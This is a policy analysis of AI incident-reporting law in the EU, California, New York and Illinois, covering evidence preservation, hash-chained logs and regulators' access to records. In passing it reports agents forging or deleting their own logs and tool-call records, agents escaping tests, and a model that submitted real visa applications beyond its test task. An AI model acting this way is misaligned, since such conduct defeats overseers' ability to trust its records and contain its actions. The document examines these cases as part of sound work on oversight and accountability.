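Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and to report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

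The article does not specify a number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets time limits for the companies that sign it, and these largely follow Article 73.

| Event | High-risk systems, Article 73 | General-purpose models, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cyber security breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
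| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The Code is stricter about updates. A signatory must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days. The Commission has a separate reporting template for these models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission considers it essential for providers to track relevant information before any serious incident occurs.

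The draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover this duty. Latham & Watkins suggest that companies subject to both regimes use the guidance as a reference point and align their procedures where possible.

The five-day limit for cyber security breaches is legally difficult because Article 3(49) does not list such breaches among its harms. Fischer and Presta note that Commission guidelines treat them as serious incidents but are not binding. If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers and copies some files without causing serious damage, the Code appears to require a report within five days, while the Act arguably requires none. Commentators therefore disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it did, while Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act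 Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that it did but that future incidents may fall outside the definition.

### Whether the high-risk reporting duty already applies

Article 73 already applies, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which still gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. However, the logging duties do not begin until December 2027 at the earliest.

If that date counts, a provider of hiring software may already have to report discrimination within 15 days, even though the Act does not require it to keep the evidence. It would have to establish the cause from whatever records it had kept for its own reasons. A provider with poor records would struggle to establish a causal link, so it might never trigger the duty to report immediately.

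The stronger reading, however, is that the duty does not yet bind anybody, because the Omnibus also postponed the classification rules in Article 6. Article 6 refers to the lists in Annexes I and III, but it also exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, and a provider cannot claim or lose that exemption before the article applies. This weakens the opposing argument that the lists already identify the systems well enough for Article 73 to apply.

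The Commission could remove most of the doubt by giving the starting date in its final guidance. Until then, a provider that learns of a serious injury can protect itself by sending a short voluntary report, which costs much less than a dispute over whether the provider broke the law. Article 55 already applies, so the doubt does not affect it.

### Critical safety incidents in California, New York and Illinois

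The three state laws define a critical safety incident in identical terms, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The definition has four categories:

- unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
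- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The second and fourth categories depend on the meaning of "catastrophic risk". Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the New York definition, which covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen in one of the listed ways, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

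| Law | In force | Normal deadline | Required contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Little more than the date and a brief summary |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | Little more than the date and a brief summary |

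California developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack also requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within a shorter deadline of 24 hours. A developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one but does not have to, whereas EU law requires updates.

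The Office of Emergency Services also accepts reports from the public, but it is required to review only those from developers. An outsider could therefore report an incident that the developer had missed and receive no answer.

On 10 November 2026, New York opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but both apply to the same events, and hardly any have occurred so far. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met the definition.

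### Whether a report should depend on proven harm

Arnold and Llerena argue that this threshold defeats the purpose of reporting. Three of the four categories require actual harm. By the time a frontier model has contributed to 50 deaths, they write, the government and the public will already know most of what such a report would contain.

The fourth category covers danger before any harm occurs, but an incident must meet all of several conditions. Suppose a developer finds that one of its agents has deleted part of its own activity log. The agent may have been hiding something or clearing disk space. To tell which, engineers might have to reconstruct the session, read the agent's written reasoning and run the task again. They would then have to judge whether the behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and experts may well disagree about that. Until they finish, the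 developer can honestly say that it has not discovered a critical safety incident.

In Arnold and Llerena's view, the legal duty to report therefore depends on the results of an inquiry that the report itself would start. They would have developers report theft of a model or loss of control even when nobody is hurt. More generally, they would base the duty on whether the information is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or cyber security, and failures of safety measures could all qualify.

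Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report an incident once there is a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the harm, or, after a death, once it suspects this. It does not have to prove the cause first. In most cases, however, the listed harm must still have happened.

The main objection to a lower threshold is that it would overwhelm authorities with reports. *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (Common Dreams, September 2026) described investigations on that scale. If companies reported 20,000 events a year and an official spent two hours on each, the work would occupy more than 20 people full-time, and they might still miss the most important one. Reporting also takes time from the engineers trying to contain the incident.

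Given this figure, the concern is realistic, though the figure counts events under investigation, many of which may prove trivial or share a cause. Arnold and Llerena also suggest ways to reduce the burden. A company could send a simple notice first and a full report only after resolving the event or when officials asked for one. It could report less urgent events periodically or combine them in anonymous totals.

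These measures answer most of the objection about cost, because a notice of a few lines takes little time to write and a table of totals is quick to read. A harder objection to answer is that a duty based on what would change the government's understanding is vaguer than the present definition, and a company could sincerely misjudge it. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the categories through regulations. They acknowledge that states often lack the technical expertise this would require.

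Supporters of the existing laws can also argue that a narrow duty is a reasonable start. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But if companies send almost no reports in the first years, legislators will have little evidence to help them improve the rules. The case for a wider duty is strong for short notices but much weaker for full reports.

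### Near misses, training and internal use

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Neither Article 73 nor the state laws generally require companies to report near misses, although one involving deception could meet the fourth state category. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the research centre GovAI in September 2026, recommends making such reports mandatory. Hoefer explains that, unlike a single accident, a collection of near misses can show what almost fails repeatedly.

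Near misses are also the events most likely to overload a reporting system. A large training run may include thousands of blocked attempts to reach the internet, each showing that a safeguard worked. Totals by type would probably be enough for these, with individual reports for near misses in which only luck prevented harm.

Many recent incidents happened while developers were testing their models. Arnold and Llerena stress that the models a company uses internally are often more capable than those it sells and may run with fewer safeguards. GovAI therefore wants reporting rules to cover training, evaluation and internal use explicitly.

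California already covers internal use to some extent. A developer's report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use, but the incident must still meet the narrow definition. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* also requires large frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries may alert officials to a dangerous model before an incident, but a risk assessment is a forecast and may leave out the close calls it was based on.

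In the EU, the Code of Practice applies throughout a model's life, including before release. The Act's reach is less certain. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found that legal experts questioned how far regulators' powers extend when a model escapes from a test.

Companies sometimes report more than the law requires. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. Wheatley (2026) writes in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that the company revealed six more incidents at the same time. Such reports are useful, but the company chooses the threshold for reporting and can change it.

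Some incidents may not involve a frontier developer. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available AI models running on local computers to power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next. If a criminal released such a worm, the state laws might not require anybody to report it, because the models may be too small to count as frontier models. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models, but the developer of a freely downloadable model usually cannot see how people use it.

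### California's proposals and the federal process

On 18 November 2026 the state government published recommendations for strengthening California's law. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they would expand incident reporting and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

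That power would depend on much earlier reports, because a state that learns of a dangerous model 15 days after the developer discovered the problem will often be too late to shut the model down. The 24-hour rule would help only if the developer had recognised an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The recommendations are not law, so the present definition and deadlines apply until the legislature changes them.

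Fischer and Presta note that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report an AI agent's escape, but in October 2026 the Trump administration began building a reporting process. Its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose incidents immediately. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

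The next day, the three federal agencies published their voluntary practices, which include notifying the government. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight set by its operator. An event can qualify without harming outsiders, and it may occur in development, evaluation or use. They define a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

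Another Anthropic case shows how much wider this definition is. In a test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. In May and August 2026, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Hoefer considers this very close to what the federal agencies call a control incident. It would almost certainly not be a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and nothing suggests the model was deceiving Anthropic.

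The federal definition is also narrower because, when an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in an email, the agencies do not treat the agent's behaviour as the primary cause of a control incident. The task force's process is meant to cover such attacks too. The agencies also leave severity scores for future work, so companies still have to decide which uninstructed actions are "significant".

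These voluntary practices could become binding through California law. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules, if the document is intended to address catastrophic risk and its standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chose to report under an accepted federal document would break California law if it then failed to follow that document.

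### Keeping a register of decisions not to report

Under all of these rules, the company decides whether an event must be reported. If it decides against reporting, the authority normally hears nothing and cannot check whether the decision was careful. Article 73 does not require a provider to record why it decided not to report.

EU data-protection law offers a model. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, an organisation responsible for personal data must notify the authority of a data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Article 33(5) requires it to document every breach, including those it does not have to report. The record must cover the breach's facts, effects and remedial action, so that the authority can check whether the organisation followed the rules. The European Data Protection Board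 also recommends recording the reason for any decision not to notify.

An AI developer could keep a similar register of events that its staff or monitors flag as possible incidents. Each entry would identify the relevant logs and give the legal test applied, the result and the reason. The developer could record routine events, such as blocked connections, as daily totals.

An authority could check the register by reading a random sample of its entries. If a company had wrongly dismissed 5% of the events, a sample of 60 entries would contain at least one mistake about 95% of the time. A register would therefore let a small agency supervise a large developer without receiving tens of thousands of reports. Officials would still need access to the logs behind the sampled entries, because a company that had misunderstood an event would probably have described it wrongly too.

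A register can reveal slow detection if each entry gives both the date of the event and the date the company discovered it, though it cannot include events that nobody noticed. In the Philadelphia case, the entry would have shown a gap from July to late September, which a report sent promptly after discovery need not include.

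## Preserving evidence after an incident and proving it unaltered

Preservation after an incident has to cover the AI system as well as its log, and it has to start before ordinary work changes either of them. Suppose a hospital's triage system wrongly ranks a patient with chest pain. The log shows what the nurse entered and where the system placed the patient, but not why. To find out, an investigator would want to enter the same data into the same software, but the supplier may have replaced that software within days. The hospital could then be unable to explain the ranking, even if it keeps the log for the full retention period.

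Ordinary work can destroy evidence, usually without any intent to hide it. Companies update their models, sometimes without telling customers. Computers clear their caches (temporary stores of data) within seconds or minutes. Engineers repair faults, which can destroy the evidence of what caused them. If the supplier corrects how its software handles blank fields and keeps no copy of the old code, patients are safer but nobody can test what went wrong.

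### What an investigator needs

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) follows an invented incident from discovery to report. A financial advice firm uses an AI assistant that runs on another company's model. Over a few weeks, the assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product to the firm's clients and then makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the model's training examples, planted a false document in the database the assistant consults, or hidden instructions in a message. The cause could also be a model update or a weak check on transactions.

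To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need:

- the exact model version, because an update may have changed the assistant's behaviour;
- the system prompt and everything else the model read, including clients' messages and documents from the database;
- each tool call, meaning each request the assistant sent to other software, and the reply;
- the surrounding software, which controls what reaches the model and which transactions go through;
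- the settings, such as how much randomness the model uses when it chooses words;
- alerts from monitoring programs, which show when the firm could first have known;
- human decisions, such as who approved a transaction and what that person saw at the time.

In the example, the developer has the model and its training data, and concludes with high confidence that poisoned examples caused the behaviour. The firm has logs but no access to the model's internals. It can show that the suspicious database entry does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the transaction checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion. The regulator has only transcripts and the version name it was given. It later learns that the developer has already updated the model, so the regulator's own tests are weak evidence about the version that caused the harm.

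A version name is weak evidence, because a developer can change the model and keep the name. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want "model-version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the model version, configuration and database contents that produced it. They think the AI Act's record-keeping rules point toward such a link but note that the Act does not define one.

Even with the right version, an investigator may not see the fault again, because many models generate text partly at random. If a fault appears in 2% of runs, ten replays have only an 18% chance of showing it, and a 95% chance would take 149 replays. If a supplier runs the old software ten times and reports no problem, that is therefore weak evidence that the fault does not exist. An investigator can reduce the uncertainty by using the original settings and random seed (the number from which the computer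 generates its random choices), if someone saved them.

### Which evidence disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the shortest-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this practice to AI and rank nine kinds of evidence from shortest-lived to longest-lived.

| Rank | Evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working memory of the AI chips | Until the chip overwrites it, during a request or soon afterwards |
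| 2 | The full text given to the model, including retrieved documents | Usually until the request ends, unless the server logs it |
| 3 | Tool calls and network traffic on their way | Until delivery, unless a program is already capturing them |
| 4 | Memory of the computer running the software | Until the program overwrites it or stops |
| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | Until routine deletion, if logging was on |
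| 6 | The database the system consults | Until someone adds, removes or reorganises documents |
| 7 | Saved records of an agent's actions, and its stored memory | Depends on what the software saves and later changes |
| 8 | The model's weights | Long-lasting for whoever holds them |
| 9 | Training data and the history of how the model was made | The most stable |

A legal duty to preserve evidence after an incident comes too late for the first three kinds of evidence. By the time a doctor suspects the triage system, the exact text its model received is gone unless the server was already logging it. This evidence is available only if it was recorded in advance, so a preservation duty depends on the recording duty before it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider recovering the chips' memory largely aspirational with current tools, so a regulator would gain little by demanding it.

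Weights and training data are long-lasting and often explain the most about a cause, but they usually stay with the developer. The hospital or firm that first notices the harm has only the logs. It can save those if it acts quickly, but it has to ask the supplier to keep the old version, and the supplier may have to ask the model company.

The ranking is a sensible starting point, though its order will not suit every company. For example, if an AI system's logs last two years but it consults a database that changes every night, preserving the database is far more urgent than preserving the logs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their procedure as an initial framework and have not tested it on a set of real investigations. A company could improve on it by recording how long each kind of evidence lasts on its own computers.

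The nine ranks also leave out people's memories. That evening, the nurse may remember why she left a field blank, but a month later she may remember only the explanation her colleagues have settled on. Interviews should therefore begin as early as file copying. Approvals also require early interviews, because a log that contains only the word "approved" does not show whether the person approved the action the software then carried out.

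### Repairing a system without destroying the evidence

Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act directly affects repairs. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it requires the provider to inform the authorities before "any investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that could hide the causes of the incident.

The last words mean that a general report of the incident is not enough. If the triage supplier reports the man's injury on Monday and wants to reverse its software update on Wednesday, it must also tell the authorities about the reversal, but it does not have to wait for an answer.

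Requiring notice rather than permission matters a great deal when the harm is continuing. For example, a faulty version used by 40 hospitals might wrongly delay two patients an hour in total, and the supplier might find the fault at 6 p.m. on a Friday. If the supplier needed permission and the authority's office opened at 9 a.m. on Monday, the software would delay another 126 patients in the meantime. A notice takes a few minutes to write, so the supplier can send one and reverse the update the same evening. The drafting is sound on this point because it keeps the authority informed without letting it veto an urgent repair.

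However, the rule does little to preserve evidence, because the old version may no longer exist by the time an official reads the notice. Article 73(6) would protect much more if it required the provider to copy the system before altering it. This is easier with software than with a wrecked train, since the provider can keep the faulty version, its settings and its database on an isolated computer and still correct the version that hospitals use. Without such a requirement, the authority would have to ask for a copy quickly.

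The scope of the wording is also open to argument. It restricts an "investigation" that alters the system. The better reading is that a repair that could hide the cause should count, because the same paragraph lists corrective action as part of the investigation, though a provider could argue that an emergency repair is not an investigation. The provider has a stronger argument about timing. The paragraph starts with investigations that follow the provider's report of the incident, and the restriction refers back to them. Read literally, it does not cover changes made between discovery and the report, a period that can last up to 15 days and is when a worried company is most likely to start changing the system.

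A deployer can sometimes end the danger without altering the software. If the hospital stops using the ranking and lets nurses set the order themselves, the faulty version stays intact. Article 26 already requires a deployer to suspend use when it has reason to think that the system presents a risk. Suspension works well in triage, where people did the job before the software. It is harder where the system controls something that must keep running, such as part of an electricity network.

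Shutting down an AI agent that is attacking other companies' computers stops the attack but erases whatever was in the memory of the computer running the agent. Engineers can sometimes cut the agent off from the network and leave that computer running while they copy its memory, but this is safe only if they are sure that the agent has no other way out. If they are not sure, they should shut the agent down, because losing some evidence is a smaller harm than letting the attack continue. The company can at least record what evidence it lost, when and why.

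### The gap in the US state laws

Companies that must report to California, New York or Illinois face no comparable restriction. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the three state laws do not specify what investigation follows a report or what evidence the developer must keep. The documents that developers do have to keep, such as unredacted safety frameworks, describe a company's plans rather than how a model behaved on a particular day.

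Suppose a developer deletes usage logs after 30 days. Its model causes a critical safety incident on 1 March, and the developer discovers it on 20 March. Under California's 15-day limit, the report is due on 4 April, four days after the log is deleted on 31 March. The developer could therefore meet its deadline after losing evidence it needed. New York's 72-hour limit would make the report due on 23 March, while the log still exists, but officials would then have eight days to request it, and the law does not require the developer to pause deletion in the meantime.

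Many developers would stop routine log deletion anyway, because their engineers want to know the cause and their lawyers know that courts can penalise a company for losing evidence when a lawsuit is likely. The gap does most damage when a company has decided that an event is probably not reportable and sees no reason to stop deleting logs. If it changes its mind two months later, the logs that would show whether the event was reportable are gone.

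A GovAI brief by Zaheed Kara recommends closing this gap with laws that specify what data frontier developers must preserve and, separately, require more reliable ways of identifying which agent did what. The two proposals belong together because, when hundreds of agents share the same tools and accounts, a developer could preserve every log entry and still be unable to connect an action with the agent that took it. The brief's main evidence is the Hugging Face breach. The voluntary investigations that followed were too limited in scope to settle important questions.

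A list of required data can become outdated. A list written for chatbots in 2023 would probably have included prompts and answers but not the messages that agents now send to each other. A duty to keep "relevant" data stays current longer, but it is vague enough that a company could read it narrowly. The law could state that duty and let an agency keep the list up to date, as the United States has chosen to do for cyberattacks.

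### CIRCIA's link between reports and evidence

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) links reporting to preserving data more closely than any of the AI laws does. It covers organisations in sectors such as energy, healthcare and finance. They will have to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Organisations that have to report must also preserve the relevant data, following procedures that CISA sets in a rule.

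CISA proposed that rule in April 2024. An organisation would have to start preserving data once it reasonably believed an incident had occurred, even before filing a report. It would then keep the data for at least two years after its latest required report, so each new report would restart the period. The data would include relevant log entries, network data, messages exchanged with the attacker and any forensic reports. The organisation would not have to create records it did not already have.

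None of this is binding yet, and CISA can still change the proposed two-year period. The Act called for a final rule by October 2025, but CISA missed that date. Companies were still waiting for the rule on 28 September 2026, and Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, described key details as uncertain.

The proposal has two strengths as a model for AI law. The duty to preserve would begin on suspicion, which closes the gap that Article 73(6) leaves between discovering an incident and reporting it, and it would cover data as well as the affected system. In the California example, a similar rule would have stopped the deletion on or soon after 20 March, so the log from 1 March would have survived.

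CIRCIA's preservation rule would be less useful if lawmakers copied it unchanged, because it places the duty on the organisation that suffers an attack. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would preserve its own network records. The agent's instructions, reasoning and tool calls would be on the developer's computers, and CIRCIA might not require the developer to keep any of them. An AI version would have to cover the company whose system caused the incident. It would also need a recording duty, since an organisation that logged nothing would have nothing to preserve.

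### The federal practices of October 2026

The closest federal guidance for AI developers is voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. The fifth is to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and the sixth is to limit and shut down the unwanted activity. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, considers the document the most detailed federal cyber security guidance so far for the environments in which companies test AI models.

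The order of the two practices could mislead a company in an emergency. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026; "SI" stands for super intelligence) summarises them as collecting evidence and "then" shutting down the activity. The agencies' list does not contain the word "then", and in their introduction they tell organisations to apply the practices throughout an incident. They also advise developers to build ways to block or terminate an agent rapidly. The agencies therefore give no good reason to leave a dangerous agent running while staff gather files.

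Another of the practices can make evidence harder to collect. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, to stop agents from coordinating without permission or leaving something behind for later. The developer sets up a computer or virtual machine for one task and then discards it. This is good containment, but it also discards the machine's memory, its local files and any logs stored only there. A developer that follows the advice needs to send the logs elsewhere while the task is running.

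Automation could help with both problems. The agencies recommend that developers write a control policy that sets out the intended response to particular scenarios, with software to enforce it. Under such a policy, each emergency stop could also automatically save the model version, the settings and the last few minutes of activity, and suspend routine deletion. An engineer doing all of this by hand during an emergency would probably miss something. The developer should test the arrangement in the drills that the agencies also recommend, since a copying program that delays the shutdown would do more harm than good.

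In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, and it published the results in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for further work, along with updating the agency's general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents. Companies generally use those guidelines voluntarily too. Until a law or contract refers to such documents, a developer that ignores them may look careless but does not break a preservation rule.

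### How a hash chain exposes an edited log

Copying evidence quickly does not prove it is genuine. The company that owns the log can usually edit it, and often has a reason to. AI agents may be able to edit it too. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, cites an investigation of the Hugging Face breach which found that agents had tried to forge, edit or delete parts of the record. He concludes that evidence about agents should not depend only on files the agents can reach.

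A hash chain makes later edits visible. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code of fixed length, called the file's hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing one character produces a completely different one. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

The chain works as follows:

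1. The system writes a log entry in a fixed format. The format matters because even an extra space would change the hash.
2. It calculates a hash from the new entry and the hash of the previous entry together.
3. It stores the result, which becomes an ingredient of the next entry's hash.
4. At set times, it sends the latest hash to an outside party, which records when it arrived. This step is called anchoring.
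5. An investigator later recalculates the chain from the stored entries and compares the last result with the hash that the outside party holds.

In symbols, if *e*ₙ is entry number *n* and *H* is the hash function, then

*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

Each hash therefore depends on every entry before it. A toy version, simple enough to check by hand, multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the new entry, divides the result by 997 and keeps the remainder. For the first entry, the previous hash is set to zero.

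The triage log for the man with chest pain has four entries. At 19:02 the nurse enters his pulse, 118. At 19:03 the system places him 14th in the queue. At 19:40 a monitor issues alert code 6 because he has been waiting too long, and at 23:05 a doctor moves him to first place. Multiplying the first hash, 118, by 31 and adding 14 gives 3,672. Dividing that by 997 leaves a remainder of 681, which is the second hash. Repeating the calculation for the other two entries gives a last hash of 596, which the hospital lodges with an outside timestamping service.

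Later, somebody changes the second entry from 14 to 4, so that the system appears to have ranked the man near the top.

| Entry | Number in the log | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pulse | 118 | 118 | 118 |
| 2. Place in the queue | 14, changed to 4 | 681 | 671 |
| 3. Monitor alert | 6 | 180 | 867 |
| 4. Doctor's correction | 1 | 596 | 956 |

If the editor changes only the entry, the investigator finds the problem at once, because the second entry now hashes to 671 while the log still contains 681. If the editor also recalculates all the later hashes, the altered log is consistent, and nobody could detect the change from the log alone. The investigator can still detect it by comparing the log's final hash, 956, with the 596 held by the outside service.

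The mismatch proves that the log has changed since the hospital lodged the hash, but it doesn't show where. To find the altered entry, the investigator would need the earlier hashes or another copy of the log. Lodging hashes more often also helps locate the change. If the service also held the hash of each entry, the first difference would appear at entry two.

The toy formula is too simple for real use because the editor could also change the alert code in the third entry from 6 to 316, and the chain would again end in 596. SHA-256 prevents this repair because nobody can work out which second change would cancel the first. It also covers the whole entry, including the time and the software version, not just one number.

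### Choosing what to lodge, where and how often

The outside party receives only hashes, so the hospital can keep the log and its patient data on its own computers. The hospital should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider who knew the format could try every possible place in the queue until one matched. The hospital also has to keep the log itself, because a hash can be used to check a file but not to recover a deleted one.

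Brömme proposes storing the hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. He accepts that a trusted timestamping service or a public log could do the same job under different assumptions. Website security already uses a similar system called Certificate Transparency, in which companies that issue certificates identifying websites submit them to public logs, so anyone can check what has been issued. For a hospital, a timestamping service would probably be simpler than a blockchain and just as useful, as long as neither the hospital nor its supplier can rewrite the service's records.

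The longer the interval between lodgings, the more time someone has to alter the log undetected. If the hospital lodges a hash every midnight, somebody who learns of the mistake at 23:05 has 55 minutes to rewrite the evening's entries and produce a flawless chain. The service would receive 956 instead of 596, and every later check would confirm the false version. Lodging a hash every minute would almost remove this opportunity. A busy company can combine thousands of entries into a single hash, instead of sending each entry's hash separately, and still prove later that a particular entry was among them.

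Brömme suggests sending routine entries in periodic batches and immediately lodging important ones, such as human approvals, data transfers, changes to an agent's access rights and signs of an incident. This keeps the cost down, but the company has to decide in advance what is important. In the triage case, the 14th place looked entirely routine when the system assigned it, so the hospital would do better to lodge all entries at short intervals.

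Anchored records can also help an authority judge whether a report was prompt and honest. The EU's NIS2 Directive on cyber security generally requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. If a company anchored its alerts and staff decisions as they happened, an official could check what it knew at each stage. The same records could show when a provider became aware of an incident, which starts the 15-day limit under Article 73 of the AI Act. Articles 12 and 19 of the Act do not require logs to be tamper-evident, so a provider would add this protection only by choice or because a contract or standard demanded it.

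### What a hash chain cannot show

The hash chain protects only what is recorded in it. If the triage software never records that a field was blank, the chain will be intact, but the investigator will still lack the most important fact. Numbering the entries reveals later deletions, but not events the system never logged. Brömme suggests regularly checking the log against an independent list of events that should appear in it. For example, a hospital could compare its patient register with the triage log to find patients who arrived but have no ranking.

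False entries are a greater danger with agents. If an agent can write to its own log, it can record a harmless request in place of the one it sent, and the chain will preserve the false entry like any other. In the Hugging Face case, investigators reported a limited number of successful demonstrations in which agents forged the record of a tool call. A company can reduce the risk by having a separate program capture the traffic and sign each entry with a key that the agent cannot access. The protection depends on that program and the people who control it.

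The time at which an entry is lodged in an outside ledger proves that the entry existed by then, but not when the event took place. Entries from several agents may also reach the ledger in a different order from their actions, and even a correct order does not prove that one action caused the next. Brömme's design is still a proposal and has not been tested for cost, speed or security, although the underlying mathematics is well established.

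The best check on a false log is often a record that someone else made. In the case Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, and both sides had a reason to keep records of them. If the company's log had shown only 15 applications, comparing it with the department's records would have revealed the other five, even if the company's hash chain was intact. An investigator can make this comparison only if both organisations preserve their records over the same period and agree to share them.

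## Access to records for regulators and independent investigators

A company may preserve all the relevant records and still have no duty to show them to anyone. In the EU, the authority that supervises a high-risk system can demand its logs, and the European Commission can demand as much access to a general-purpose model as the developer's employees have. In the United States, a state office that receives a report of a critical safety incident may have no power to demand anything more.

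### What each level of access can show

Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide access into three levels. With black-box access, an investigator sees only a system's inputs, outputs and response times. Grey-box access adds records of the system in use, such as its logs, prompts and the database it consults. White-box access adds the model's weights, training data and development history.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a blank field on a form caused a hospital's software to move a man with chest pain down the queue. With black-box access, the regulator could invent 500 patients and submit each one twice, once with the field filled in normally and once with it blank. If 140 patients drop when the field is blank and only five rise, the blank field clearly affects the ranking. But this tests only the software running today. It does not show which version ranked the man or what the nurse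 entered.

The regulator can settle both of those points by reading the log, which requires grey-box access. It would need white-box access to learn why the software treats a blank field as a good sign. It might then find that, in the records the provider used for training, nurses had mostly left the field blank for people with minor injuries.

| Access | What the investigator has | What it can establish | What usually remains unclear |
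|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and timing | Whether the present system repeats the fault or treats one group worse | Whether the fault lies in the model, its instructions or its database |
| Grey-box | Also logs, prompts, database, tool calls and settings | What happened, in what order, and what the system had read | Why the model responded as it did |
| White-box | Also weights, training data and development history | Whether training or an update probably produced the behaviour | How far one change, among many, was responsible |

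White-box access does not guarantee that investigators can explain an incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods such as tracing behaviour to particular training examples are often approximate in large models and hard to reproduce independently, so they treat the results as indications rather than automatic proof. Access is also incomplete in practice, since an investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompt. In their example, the final report therefore gives a separate level of confidence for each finding.

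### Who can demand records

The table shows the main legal powers. Those over high-risk systems will matter in practice only when the postponed rules begin to apply.

| Who asks | Whom it asks | Ground | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authority | Provider or deployer | Supervision of a high-risk system | Documents, logs and data sets, and source code as a last resort |
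| Equality body or other rights authority | Market surveillance authority | Need for the information to do its job | Information, documents and technical tests |
| European Commission, through the AI Office | Provider of a general-purpose model | Compliance or systemic risk | Documents, answers and access up to employee level |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Frontier developer | A critical safety incident, or a scheduled summary | A short report or the summary |
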